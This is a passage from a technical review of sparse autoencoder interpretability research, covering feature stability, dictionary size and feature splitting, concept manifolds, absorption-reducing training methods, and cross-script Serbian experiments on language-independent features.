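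An unstable feature isn't necessarily noise either, because the unstable features of one SAE span much the same part of activation space as those of another. Gerasimov and colleagues show how this could happen with an artificial dataset of 100 features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lie in one plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because the SAEs found the plane but divided it up differently. In GPT-2, the unstable features are spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, so the plane is at best a simplified picture.

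Stability seems to depend on what the model has learned. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few features were stable, although some still had labels that scored well. Checking whether a feature reappears can therefore reveal a problem even when its label scores well.

### Training data and the choice of dictionary

The features also depend on how much data the SAE sees. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature. For Gemma 2 2B, the shares were:

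| Training tokens | BatchTopK SAE | L1 SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active features instead of the number on each token. By 25 million tokens, reconstruction was generally very close to the reference, but most features still had no close match. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well long before its features settle. In one moderately similar pair, the feature from the smaller training run fired on medical words, while its partner fired on mathematical expressions and code.

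More training data may not be enough to make an SAE's features stable. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same features as both amounts grow, but only under several conditions, including that every best solution to the training loss contains the same features. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the unstable share of the dictionary fell at first and then leveled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion training tokens.

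Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use the one that works best for their task, such as steering a model or removing knowledge from it. They acknowledge that their methods don't identify the right size, and that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. Ghosh and colleagues similarly advise that a small amount of data may be enough if only reconstruction matters, but that anyone who draws conclusions from individual features should check that they reappear.

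This advice is harder to apply when studying how a model stores content and form, because no score shows which dictionary did best. A researcher who counts the features that work across languages could get a different answer with another dictionary size or seed. It would be safer to repeat the count with several sizes and seeds and rely only on results that hold across all of them.

### Concepts that fill several dimensions

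One explanation for this variety is that some concepts don't have a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, studied features that need two or more dimensions. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift divides it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that are never active together. A feature for location might divide into latitude and longitude, and one for dog breeds into separate breeds. A circle doesn't divide in either way, because a point's horizontal position limits its vertical position to two values.

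To find multidimensional features, Engels and colleagues grouped GPT-2 SAE features with similar directions and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. In three of the groups, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century lay on circles in the right order. Two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, use similar circles to calculate. The researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and moved the representation of Monday to another day's place on the circle. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector did.

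An SAE can cover a circle with a few directions and use two of them for most points. It can also use many directions and only one at a time, which a sparsity penalty favors. Suppose the points are spread evenly around the circle and the SAE has $n$ evenly spaced directions. If it uses the nearest one at the best strength, the average share of squared length left unexplained is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

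The error is 18% for 4 directions, 5% for 8 and 0.6% for 24. Each feature covers an arc of the circle, and the arcs are shorter in a larger dictionary. Rotating all the directions by the same angle moves every border between arcs but leaves the error unchanged. SAEs trained with different seeds could therefore put the borders in different places and be equally accurate.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained L1 SAEs on a circle, a simple example of a manifold (a curve or surface). The SAEs tiled the circle, and the loss fell slightly with each increase in the number of features. They worry that an SAE could use much of its dictionary to tile common concepts that form manifolds, and miss rarer concepts. Suppose the $i$-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to $1/i^{1+\alpha}$, and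 the loss on a tiled concept falls in proportion to $1/n^{\beta}$ as it gets $n$ features. Then tiling takes up most of a large dictionary if $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$. In one simulation, an SAE's 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts.

However, the SAEs stopped tiling when the points also varied in their distance from the center. This may be because a ReLU feature has a fixed threshold, so a feature that covers a short arc near the center covers a longer one farther out. The circles that Engels and colleagues found also vary in distance from the center, with stronger activations farther out. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether tiling is a serious problem in practice.

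*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The study trained five kinds of SAE on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and looked at concepts such as years, days and colors. The SAEs represented each concept with many overlapping features that each covered part of it. This is between two ways an SAE could in principle represent a concept, which are a small group of features that are always active together and separate features for different parts of the concept. For years, some features fired on every year with the same last digit, and others carried information about the decade. One feature might group 1987 with 1977, and another might group it with 1985.

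In one example of splitting, described in a reply in the comments on Bussmann and Leask's post, their 768-feature SAE has one feature for weekdays, while their 49,152-feature SAE has separate features for individual days and others that cover several days. The broad feature's direction is close to the average of the directions for the days. If the model represents the days as a circle, the broad feature roughly marks its center and the narrow ones mark places around it, but neither dictionary contains the circle itself as a feature. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that researchers should interpret groups of features instead of single ones, and suggest that SAEs trained with different seeds differ because many ways of covering the same shape are equally good.

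### How to tell tiles from real divisions

Some contexts may also vary continuously. Mathematical physics spans a range between abstract algebra and field theory, so an SAE with a separate feature for "the" in each subject may have divided that range at an arbitrary point. No such range lies between Arabic and Latin script, so tiling is a more plausible explanation for features that split by subject than for features that split by script.

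Bhalla and colleagues look for tiling in how often features are active together. They set $s_i$ to 1 if feature $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't, and model the log-probability of each pattern of active features as

$$\log p(s) = c + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

$c$ is a constant, and the $h_i$ account for how often each feature fires. $J_{ij}$ is positive if two features tend to be active together, given all the others, as expected for features that jointly represent a concept. It is negative if they tend to exclude each other, as expected for features that tile a concept. These values helped the researchers find groups of features for temperature and colors without specifying those concepts in advance.

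The fact that two features exclude each other doesn't show whether the border between them is arbitrary. A feature for overdue books in English and one for overdue books in French would exclude each other whether the division came from the model or from the SAE.

A better test is to give the model inputs that fall between two clusters. Engels and colleagues did this with the days of the week in Mistral 7B and showed that the model can use the space between them. The phrase "very early on Monday" landed closer to Sunday, and "very late on Monday" landed closer to Tuesday, even though the days form seven separate clusters on the circle and so could have been seven distinct things to the model. For "the", we could use passages that move gradually from algebra to field theory. If the activations also changed gradually, the border would probably come from the SAE. If they jumped from one cluster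 to another, it would be more likely that the model treats the subjects as distinct.

Steering gives related evidence. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations step by step from the average for one day of the week to the average for the next, and the model's predictions changed smoothly. This is fairly weak evidence on its own, because a model's output probabilities change continuously with its activations, even between unrelated concepts. The evidence would be stronger if moving along the circle from Monday to Wednesday made the model predict Tuesday on the way.

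We can also check whether a border stays in the same place when the seed or the type of SAE changes. In Bhalla and colleagues' maps of the days of the week, every type of SAE had features for particular days, but the shapes of those features' regions depended on the type. The days seem to come from the model, while the exact borders come partly from the SAE. The border between base64 strings that encode readable text and those that don't would probably stay in place, since few strings fall between the two.

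For languages, useful intermediate cases would be closely related pairs, such as Spanish and Galician, and sentences that switch language halfway through. A clear gap between the activations would be evidence against tiling, but it would not show that the model stores content separately for each language. The same gap would appear if the model added a language direction to a shared representation of the content.

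## Whether broad features survive in larger dictionaries

Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for overdue books in any language. If Bricken and colleagues are right that broad features are narrow ones merged for lack of room, this feature should split as the dictionary grows and never come back. It should also disappear if Till is right, but because the sparsity penalty favors features for combinations of concepts, even if the model has a direction for overdue books. Peng and colleagues expect it to disappear in medium-sized dictionaries and return in large ones, as long as enough features can be active at once.

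If Leask and colleagues are right, any of these outcomes could occur, depending on the SAE's size, random seed and type, and none would reveal the model's own units. The view that models represent concepts independently of language and format does not firmly predict any of them, because a model could have an abstract direction that some SAEs miss.

### San Francisco and earthquakes

The best-known example of splitting in a large model is the San Francisco feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which became two features and then eleven as the dictionary grew from 1 million to 4 million to 34 million entries. Templeton and colleagues found these features by looking for similar directions across the three dictionaries. This method doesn't show whether any of the eleven still fires on references to San Francisco in general.

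Larger dictionaries also cover new subjects. The two larger ones have a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest, where even the nearest features seem unrelated to earthquakes. These resemble the novel features in Leask and colleagues' stitching experiments, which also captured something the smaller dictionary lacked. Since a larger dictionary can add new features as well as split existing ones, we can't infer from its size alone how much splitting to expect.

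All four views can account for the San Francisco example. The SAEs were trained with an L1 penalty, and Dorrell writes that dictionary learning with this penalty "cannot help splitting hierarchies". Three dictionary sizes are too few to rule out a broad feature returning in a larger dictionary. The feature split by content, into places within the city, so the example doesn't show whether features also split by language or format.

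### How common a concept has to be

Templeton and colleagues also studied which concepts have a feature. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They gave Claude a short prompt naming each concept, took the five most active features on the last token, and had the model describe what those features respond to. A person then judged whether any description specifically picked out the concept.

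Dictionaries usually had features for common concepts but not for rare ones. A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features, which is about one in a million tokens for the smallest dictionary and one in 12 million for the largest. When the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live features, the curves showing the chance of having a feature nearly coincided for the three dictionaries. By this rule, a dictionary needs around a billion live features to represent a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

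A model may know a concept even if the dictionary has no feature for it. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but "Scaling Monosemanticity" found features for only about 60% of them in its largest dictionary. Broader features can also identify something in combination. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

The researchers measured this rule on concepts that a single word can name, not on combinations of content and form. Suppose overdue books come up once in 200,000 tokens in English and once in 100 million in Serbian. If the rule also held for combinations, the English combination would get a feature in a fairly small dictionary, while the Serbian one would need a dictionary with 100 million live features.

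But a combination has a weaker claim to an entry than a missing concept does, because the SAE can already rebuild it from two other features. In the earlier calculation with $\lambda = 0.1$, a combination had to be about 15 times as common as a missing concept to win the entry. On that assumption, the sizes would be quite different:

| Feature | Live features needed under the measured rule | Live features needed if combinations must be 15 times as common |
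|---|---|---|
| Overdue book in any language | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Overdue book in English | 200,000 | 3 million |
| Overdue book in Serbian | 100 million | 1.5 billion |

A dictionary with 12 million live features would have no feature specific to Serbian text about overdue books. If its overdue-book feature fired on such text, we would call that feature abstract, but it might be abstract only because the dictionary is too small to split it. The same could be true of the Golden Gate Bridge feature when it fires on Vietnamese, since Vietnamese text about the bridge is presumably rare.

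The right-hand column also implies that, in a very large dictionary, the broad feature for overdue books could stop firing in English but continue firing in Serbian and other rare languages. This would happen if the English combination got its own feature first and absorbed the English cases. The broad feature would then seem specific to non-English text, and researchers who test abstract features with English examples first could easily miss it.

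### Features that match across dictionary sizes

The three dictionary sizes used for Claude are too few to test whether broad features return. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs at nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using about 90 million texts. They used TopK SAEs, with 32 active features per text in the four smallest, 64 in the next three and 128 in the two largest.

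They paired the features of each SAE one to one with those of each larger SAE, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and called a feature persistent if it had a partner in every larger SAE. At size 4,096, 72.6% of the Gemini features and 69.4% of the Nemotron features were persistent. When they instead required a correlation of 0.7 between the features' activations, the shares were 59.7% and 66.4%.

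This is strong evidence that larger dictionaries don't replace everything in smaller ones, but weaker evidence that the persistent features stay broad, because some narrowed features would pass the 0.7 threshold. The combined direction $(c+f)/\sqrt{2}$ from the earlier example has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with the content direction $c$, so a broad feature in the small dictionary could match a context-specific one in the large dictionary. The test on activations has a similar weakness. If a rare feature is either on or off, and a narrower one covers a fraction $s$ of its cases and nothing else, their correlation is about $\sqrt{s}$, so a feature could lose half its cases and still count as persistent.

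A comparison by Peng and colleagues partly addresses this concern. They counted how many texts each feature fires on strongly, and found that larger SAEs have about as many common features as smaller ones, plus additional rare ones. By contrast, k-means, which puts every text in exactly one group, produced smaller clusters as the number of clusters increased. Large SAEs evidently still have broad features, though these may not be the same ones found in smaller SAEs.

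Some features that don't persist would not have reappeared anyway, because SAEs also differ from one random seed to another. Peng and colleagues trained a second copy of each of three Gemini SAEs to measure this.

| Dictionary size | Features with a match in a second SAE of the same size | Features with a match in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

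At 32,768 features, the two shares are close, so the seed could account for most of the features that don't persist. At 512, the SAE finds nearly the same features with each seed, yet about two in five have no match in at least one larger dictionary. Enlarging the dictionary probably does change those features. These results support Leask and colleagues more for the rare features of large dictionaries than for the common features of small ones.

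Peng and colleagues also compared SAEs trained on different data. They split the datasets by whether they were built from Wikipedia, and separately into two random groups. They then trained SAEs with 16,384 features on each part and on the full collection. Between 26% and 59% of the features in one SAE had a match in another. For comparison, they used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data varies most. At most 15% of those directions matched, with a median of 1%.

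Most of the matching features were common in both datasets, as the theory of atomic features predicts. But none of the four parts included the collection's multilingual dataset, so this test gives little evidence about whether features that respond to the same content in different languages persist when the data changes.

### How the feature for "a" disappeared and returned

Peng and colleagues used nested categories to see what happens to a broad feature when narrower ones appear. They grouped the 200,000 most common English words by first letter and by first two letters, about 69,000 cities by country and continent, and about 123,000 species by taxonomic rank, from genus up to kingdom. For every category, they found the single feature that best detected it in half the examples, then tested that feature on the other half. On average, detection was best in dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072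 features, for broad and narrow categories at every level.

Words beginning with "a" show the predicted loss and return. The table gives the share of words in each of four groups that activated the best "a" feature in the Gemini SAEs.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

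In the dictionary of size 2,048, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had replaced the broad "a" feature in most of its cases, much as the feature for "short" replaced "starts with S" on that word. The directions of these narrow features also contained part of the "a" direction. By size 131,072, the broad feature had returned, and the narrow features no longer contained part of its direction. The median cosine similarity between features for such prefixes fell from 0.144 at size 32,768 to 0.008 at size 131,072.

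This result counts against the prediction that broad features vanish for good. But the largest SAE also had four times as many active features per text as the one with 2,048 entries, so its size may not explain why the "a" feature came back. To check this, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512, 4,096 and 32,768 features and allowed 128 to be active in each. The loss at middle sizes disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active features.

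The finding is therefore more about sparsity than dictionary size. It fits the argument that SAEs merge features so that fewer are active, and a researcher who increased the dictionary size but kept the same low L0 might never see the broad feature return. Allowing 128 active features in every SAE isn't a complete remedy, though. In the Gemini SAE with 4,096 features, it reduced the share of persistent features from 72.6% to 58.7%, perhaps because 128 was too many for a dictionary of that size.

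The largest Gemini SAE also has thousands of features that seem to be nested. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs in which a broad feature is usually active when a narrower one is, but is also active on many other texts. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns. The potato feature's top examples include Russian and French titles, and a feature for mozzarella responds to the cheese's Korean and Japanese names. The same hierarchy contains a feature for a stock sentence that breaks down a food's calories. So this SAE has divided food into narrow subjects without dividing each subject by language, but it has also learned features for particular wording.

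It isn't clear how far these results apply to models that generate text. As with the color features, training a model to produce embeddings may favor broad features, whereas a text-generating model has to keep track of exact wording and language to choose the next token. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the internal activations of language models next.

### How many active features are enough

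If too low an L0 removes broad features, researchers need a way to tell when L0 is high enough. Reconstruction error is a poor guide because mixing features can lower it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that even a small shortfall in L0 matters. In a toy model with five features, two of them active on average, an SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. But when they started an SAE at the correct solution and set L0 to 1.8, training moved it to mixed features.

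They propose measuring how similar the features' directions are to one another:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \text{average of } |\cos(d_i, d_j)| \text{ over all pairs of features}$$

Mixed features share components, so their directions are more similar. In a toy model with 11 features active on average, this similarity was lowest when L0 was 11. In SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs also did best at roughly that L0 on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, which tests how well a few features can detect some property of a text.

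Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so on this evidence they probably merge features that the model represents separately. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had up to 300 active features on average, but Claude is a much larger model and may need more.

An L0 that is too high also mixes features, but in the toy model it left many of them correct, while an L0 that was too low affected all of them. There may be no single right value for a real model. In a Gemma SAE with an L0 of 750, some features seemed to have become purer and others more mixed. A toy SAE that started with too many active features and gradually moved to the right number learned the correct features, but one that started with too few never fully recovered.

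The measure is biased against Bricken and colleagues' view that the model's true features form clusters with similar directions, because it treats similar directions as a sign of error. If that view is right, a correct SAE would score worse than one that had merged each cluster. The benchmark results don't depend on the assumption that similar directions are errors, so their agreement with the measure is more persuasive. However, the measure had a broad, shallow minimum at one layer of Gemma, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it more for ruling out values that are clearly too low than for finding the best one.

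A weak penalty can also cause splitting. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes small networks trained on three tasks of four bits each, which limited the number of meaningful features. With an L1 penalty of at least 0.1, the number of features leveled off as the dictionary grew from half to 16 times the size of the network's hidden layer, although a penalty of 10 suppressed the features entirely. With a penalty of 0.01, the number kept growing. Splitting therefore doesn't have to continue as the dictionary grows, but a count that levels off doesn't show whether the features are broad or narrow.

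### Training an SAE to keep its broad features

Researchers can also change the training so that broad features are harder to lose. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) nest dictionaries of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$ inside one another. The SAE is trained to reconstruct each activation vector from the first $m_1$ features alone, again from the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary.

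Suppose "starts with S" is among the first features and "short" comes later. The smallest dictionary has no "short" feature to replace the broad one, so switching off "starts with S" on the word "short" would increase that dictionary's error.

A Matryoshka SAE's smallest dictionary risks having too few entries for everything it must describe. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* explains that such a dictionary can lower its error by merging features that tend to occur together. The one-entry pet feature in the earlier example, with a little dog and a little cat mixed in, shows this merging. A Matryoshka SAE could keep that impure feature permanently and use later ones to correct it. Nesting also doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

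*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a penalty computed over a batch of texts. For each feature, the method finds the other feature with the most similar direction, takes the square root of each one's summed squared strengths over the batch, and adds the two results. Suppose four texts share a concept. If one feature fires on all four at strength 1, it contributes $\sqrt{4} = 2$. If two features each fire on two of the texts at strength 1, they contribute $\sqrt{2} + \sqrt{2}$, or about 2.83. An L1 penalty would be 4 either way, so it does not favor keeping the concept in one feature. The method weights the new penalty by the squared similarity of the two directions, so perpendicular features incur none.

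Jin and colleagues compared the methods on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, training five SAEs with each method. Each SAE had 65,536 features, with 100 active on average. They measured absorption with the same first-letter task as Chanin and colleagues. The prediction score is 1 if replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged, and 0 if it does no better than setting the activations to zero.

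| SAE | Absorption rate | Average similarity to nearest feature | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 19.1% | 0.33 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 0.19 | 0.9597 |
| BatchTopK with C2R | 6.6% | 0.10 | 0.9628 |

C2R reduced absorption by about two thirds with no loss of accuracy, and the Matryoshka SAE reduced it further with a small loss. That loss did not appear at layer 20 of the same model, where the Matryoshka SAE scored 0.9727 and the BatchTopK SAE 0.9706. On Llama 3 8B, C2R reduced absorption from 14.7% to 4.1% and the Matryoshka SAE reduced it to 3.5%, and both scored within 0.001 of the BatchTopK SAE.

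Up to a point, an SAE can keep its broad first-letter features with almost no drop in its prediction score, but a stronger or broader penalty lowers the score more. When Jin and colleagues doubled the strength of C2R's penalty, absorption fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, but the prediction score fell from 0.963 to 0.952. When they applied the penalty to all pairs of features instead of just the nearest ones, absorption fell to 2.6% and the score to 0.944.

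This suggests that ordinary SAEs lose these features because of how researchers train them, rather than because the model's activations require it. It doesn't prove that the model itself represents the broad features, because both methods favor broad features by design. If a model represented overdue books separately in English and French, the two directions would probably be similar, and C2R's penalty would push the SAE to merge them. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress such genuine distinctions.

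Their comparison also used only one dictionary size, so it doesn't show whether the broad features would survive in a dictionary ten times as large. Absorption in ordinary SAEs gets worse as the dictionary grows, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that average rates reached about 35% in Chanin and colleagues' wider set of SAEs.

### When a shared direction is cheaper

A broad feature might also survive because using it in place of several narrow ones lowers the loss. Zhang and colleagues' threshold, given earlier, predicts when one shared direction gives a lower loss than several narrow features that are active together. In artificial data with 30 combinations of settings, the shared direction began to give a lower loss within 6% of the predicted point. SAEs trained on some of those settings came within one active feature of the predicted value in 12 of 16 cases.

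They then tested a 32,768-feature SAE for Pythia 160M, using families of words such as "fruit" with "apple", "banana" and "pear". The predicted threshold varies between families, and the lower it is, the more the dictionary should favor the family's shared direction over its members' directions. On families they had set aside for the final test, the correlation between the threshold and how much the dictionary favored the shared direction was −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. Randomly assembled families didn't reproduce this correlation.

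There are several reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Zhang and colleagues first registered a different measure, based on which single feature fired most strongly. It gave a correlation of +0.41, but the theory required −0.6 or lower. They traced the failure to the effect of family size and then developed the new measure, which they fixed before testing the final set. The theory is also about how many members of a family are active at once, but they used the number of words in the family instead. Finally, adding the shared direction to the model's activations changed its predictions exactly as much as adding the direction of a family member, so the model may not treat the shared direction as separate.

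The theory also suggests that by protecting broad features, Matryoshka SAEs may lose narrow ones, including the context-specific features that would reveal content-form entanglement. Suppose the broad feature is always present and each narrow one adds a part of length $\alpha$. Activating a narrow feature then reduces the error by $\alpha^2$, which is worthwhile only if the penalty $\lambda$ for activating it is smaller than $\alpha^2$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a Matryoshka SAE drops the narrow detail once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.25, whereas an ordinary SAE with two narrow features active would keep them until $\lambda$ reached 0.5.

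### The same test on a text-generating model

None of these experiments tracks a feature for the same content in several forms as the dictionary grows. First letters, places and species form trees, in which each narrow category belongs to one broader category at each level. A combination of content and form belongs to two broader categories at once, as "overdue book in Serbian" belongs with both overdue books and Serbian text. A larger dictionary could keep the broad feature for overdue books and lose the one for Serbian text, or the reverse.

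To test this, researchers could write a few hundred ideas in each of several forms, such as English, French, Serbian and code comments, and label every passage with its idea and form. They would then train SAEs of many sizes on one layer of a text-generating model. At each size, they would need to vary the number of active features, which Peng and colleagues did only in part, and repeat the training with several seeds. For each idea, they would use half the passages to find the feature that best detects it, then measure how often that feature fires in each form in the other half. They should choose ideas and forms with a wide range of frequencies, so that a feature doesn't seem abstract just because the dictionary is too small to include features specific to a rare language.

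If the broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew, regardless of how many features could be active per token, that would support Bricken and colleagues. If they disappeared only when few features could be active (a low L0), the sparsity penalty would be the more likely cause. If the results changed with the seed, that would support Leask and colleagues. A first version of this experiment could use Google's public SAEs for Gemma 3, which come in a wide range of sizes, though they may have too few active features per token for the broad features to return.

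## Which features stay active when only the form of a text changes

Researchers can also keep the dictionary fixed and change the text. When a sentence is translated or written in another script, the features that stay active probably respond to its content, and those that switch off depend on its form. In the earlier example, the English and French sentences about an overdue book share one of three features in dictionary A, which separates content from form, but none in dictionary B, which combines them.

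Translation is an imprecise way to test which features stay active when only the form of a text changes, because it changes the words and grammar, and sometimes the meaning too. Changing only the letters would be a cleaner test.

### Serbian in two scripts

Serbian speakers use both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a program can convert text from one to the other almost letter by letter. The word for "book", for example, is "knjiga" in Latin and "књига" in Cyrillic. A few Cyrillic letters correspond to two Latin ones, as "њ" does to "nj". Converting a sentence replaces most of the tokens the model reads but keeps the language, wording and meaning the same.

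Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, ran this test on five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The dataset has 30 triplets, each with a sentence, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, in English and both Serbian scripts. Karne took the activation vector of each text's last token at three or four layers per model and listed which of an SAE's 65,536 features were active.

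To compare two texts with active features $A$ and $B$, Karne used the Jaccard overlap:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two texts each activate 50 features, an overlap of 0.58 means that they share about 37, because 63 features are then active on at least one of them, and 37/63 is roughly 0.58. An overlap of 0.28 means that they share about 22. The overlap can seem low even when two texts share most of their features. If they share two thirds, for example, it is only 0.5.

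Averaged over all models and layers, the same sentence in the two scripts had an overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. In the example with 50 features, 22 of the 37 shared features would be shared even by unrelated sentences. The sentence's other 28 features distinguish it from unrelated sentences, and about 15 of them, or roughly half, stay active when the script changes.

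The average hides a large difference between models. The middle column below averages the results for the two scripts.

| Model size | Same sentence, other script | Paraphrase, same script | Unrelated sentence, other script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 1 billion | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 4 billion | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 12 billion | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 27 billion | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

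Karne concludes that changing the script affects the features less than paraphrasing does. That is true of the three larger models, but at 1 billion parameters there is little difference, and in the smallest model paraphrasing has the smaller effect. In that model, the features active for the same sentence in two scripts overlap hardly more than those for two unrelated Serbian sentences in one script, which have an overlap of 0.48.

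The trend is even steeper after allowing for the overlap between unrelated sentences. With 50 active features per text, the smallest model would keep about 4 of the 21 features that an unrelated sentence wouldn't share, and the largest about 22 of 33. Each model has its own SAEs, so part of the trend could come from the SAEs, and 30 sentences is a small sample. But the trend is probably not a coincidence, because with each increase in model size the overlap for the same sentence rises while the overlap for unrelated sentences falls.

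### Changing script, wording and language separately

A second study, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), adds Russian and uses 300 sentences from a professionally translated collection of news, textbook and travel writing. Native speakers checked the machine-written paraphrases and corrected those that were wrong or unnatural, including 29% of the Serbian ones. The main results are for Gemma 3 27B, with a 16,384-feature SAE at each of its 62 layers.

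| What differs | Texts compared | Average overlap | Features kept, if both texts activate equally many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin | 0.73 | 84% |
| Wording | English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 | 77% |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 67% |
| All three | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 56% |
| All three and the meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 23% |

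We shouldn't read much into the exact order of the first three rows. Serbian and Russian are closely related, so a comparison of Serbian with Korean would probably give a lower figure. Translating also involves choosing words, so the third row includes some of the effect of wording.

The fourth row is the most informative. The English sentence and the Russian paraphrase have no script, language or wording in common, yet they share more than half of their features, compared with about a quarter for unrelated texts. This count, which the Golden Gate Bridge example couldn't provide, supports the view that models share much of their content across languages. However, 44% of the features in each text have no match in the other.

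The overlap between English and Russian drops over the first few layers, rises to a peak of 0.57 somewhat before the middle of the network, and then declines toward the output. The overlap between the two Serbian scripts stays high until close to the end and then falls sharply. We would expect roughly this pattern if the early layers compute the text's meaning and the later layers select particular tokens.

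Jaccard overlap counts weakly and strongly active features equally. Karne doesn't report a version weighted by activation strength, so some of the shared features may be only weakly active.

### Larger dictionaries and more active features

If broad features split by script or language as a dictionary grows, the overlap between forms should fall. Karne tested this with SAEs of 262,144 features, 16 times as many as in the main experiment. Overlap between the Serbian scripts went from 0.73 to 0.70, and the other overlaps also fell by two to four points. (The figures for this check and for those on sparsity and pooling below come from an earlier version of the paper, in which the English and Russian texts had an average overlap of 0.34 instead of 0.39.)

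A drop from 0.73 to 0.70 corresponds to about one feature in 50. If even a tenth of the shared features had split into Latin and Cyrillic versions, the overlap would have fallen to about 0.61. So splitting by script seems to be rare up to this size.

However, Serbian may be too uncommon for this to be a hard test. Karne cites figures for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose text is about 45% English, 5% to 6% Russian and roughly 0.2% Serbian. A concept is therefore roughly 200 times rarer in Serbian than in English, and even a dictionary 16 times larger wouldn't have room for many features specific to Serbian.

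The English and Russian texts are a better test. By the earlier estimate, a dictionary must be about 15 times as large to include a feature for a concept in English as to include one for the concept in general, so a 16-fold increase should be just enough for some features to start splitting by language. Any such splitting reduced the overlap by at most four points. That is some evidence against Bricken and colleagues' conjecture as applied to language, though 262,144 features is still few compared with the 34 million in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

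Karne also tried SAEs with a higher L0. If the sparsity penalty makes an SAE merge content with form, letting more features be active should separate them and raise the overlap. But overlap between the scripts fell to 0.66, and overlap between the English and Russian texts barely changed, from 0.34 to 0.33. This is only weak evidence against the sparsity explanation. According to Karne, the extra features were noisier, which would lower the overlap and could hide an improvement. The Gemma 3 SAEs also have L0 targets of 150 or less, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that features in two smaller models stopped mixing at an L0 of about 200.

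The general pattern also appears in other models. Overlap between the scripts was 0.65 in Gemma 3 1B and 0.72 in Gemma 3 12B. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs trained by a different group, it was only 0.48, but still higher than the overlap between languages.

### What the last token leaves out

Both Serbian studies examine only the last token. In most sentences this is a full stop, which is the same in Latin and Cyrillic text. Features that respond to full stops or to the ends of sentences will be active in both versions whatever the sentence means.

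Shared full stops inflate the overlap between a sentence and its translation, but they also inflate the overlap between unrelated sentences. The difference between the two overlaps is therefore more reliable than either number alone. The correction is imperfect because a translation often keeps a closing quotation mark, year or name at the end of the sentence, while an unrelated sentence may end differently.

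Judging by their labels, many of the shared features have little to do with content. At layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share about 16 features on average, but fewer than 4 of them have labels that describe content. At layer 53, they share about 10, of which 5 have such labels. Most of the other labels describe spelling, formatting or particular tokens. Some of these labels are surely wrong, but the high overlap in the lower half of the network can't all be evidence of shared meaning.

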